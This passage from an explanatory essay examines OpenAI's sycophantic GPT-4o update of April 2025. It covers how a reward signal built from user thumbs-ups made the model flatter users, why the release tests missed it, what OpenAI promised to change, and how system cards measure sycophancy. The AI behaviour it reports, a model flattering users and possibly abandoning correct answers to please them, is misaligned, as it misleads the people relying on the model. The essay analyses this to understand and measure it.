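OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback in its first account and explained how that had happened in its second. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software rates a model's replies and adjusts the model to make highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes,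 each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the evidence for it is limited. The same update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI thought that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Because the rollback reversed all the changes at once, the model's recovery doesn't show which one caused the sycophancy.

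### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.

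None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. In the 11 April edition of its Model Spec, published two weeks before the update, OpenAI (2025) had already told models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

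The favourable A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also supplied the new reward signal. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the same bias then makes the change look like an improvement in the test.

A separate measure helped OpenAI catch a smaller problem in June 2025, when it withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's replies, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. In April, OpenAI had no comparable count of sycophantic replies.

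OpenAI promised several changes after the GPT-4o episode:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even when the A/B results were good.
- Some users would be able to try models early and give direct feedback.
- Training would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
- Users would get more control over the model's personality.

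Most of these should help catch a sycophantic model before release, but none of them corrects what such a model has already told people. If someone returned to an old chat after the rollback, the restored model would also have had the withdrawn model's flattering replies in its context. Neither account mentions warning people who might have relied on those replies. OpenAI did admit that it hadn't announced the update in advance, and said it would announce even subtle changes in future.

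### Flattery is different from abandoning a claim

The two accounts document general flattery and validation. Neither describes GPT-4o giving a correct answer and then dropping it because a user objected.

A model that calls a user's poor business plan brilliant is being sycophantic, but it hasn't retracted an earlier claim. A model can also retract a claim without praising the user, as when it names Canberra as Australia's capital and then changes its answer after the user asks "Are you sure?" A test that looks only for compliments would miss this retraction, and a test that only challenges the model's answers without giving reasons might miss the praise for the business plan.

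Giving in and flattering could still have a common cause. If users prefer replies that agree with them, training on their ratings would presumably reward both, a possibility that Shapira and colleagues' test with a private grader left open. OpenAI's account suggests that training on approval can make a model more agreeable in general. OpenAI published neither a cave rate nor a correction rate for the update, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o also began to abandon correct answers more often. The same tendency might even have made the model quicker to accept valid corrections.

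Kashmir Hill reported on people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling." Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which reviews the episode and OpenAI's response. Outside reports like these are important evidence of how much harm a model can do by agreeing with someone, but they don't show how often models agree wrongly.

### What system cards measure

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began to publish sycophancy scores. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, it reported that GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 on messages resembling those that users send, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. In an early sample of real conversations, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

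OpenAI made these measurements on its own models, and it had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. The sample of real conversations makes it more plausible that sycophancy fell in ordinary use. But the card doesn't report a correction rate alongside the scores, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 got better at weighing evidence or, like some of Ma and colleagues' models, also became harder to correct.

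According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, the company runs its safety evaluations with the model's reasoning at the lowest level available to users, because most use is at that level, and measures capabilities with reasoning at the maximum. Testing safety at the lowest level is sensible, but Lee's small models corrected far more of their mistakes when they had room to reason, so a score from that setting might underestimate how well the same model corrects itself at a higher one.

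Developers also adjust these settings after release. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings, because users preferred faster replies. It also accidentally reduced the time at the Extended setting, which it restored on 4 February. OpenAI's release notes don't cover how this affected the model's ability to correct itself. A cave rate or correction rate measured in December might not have held in January, even though the model's name hadn't changed.
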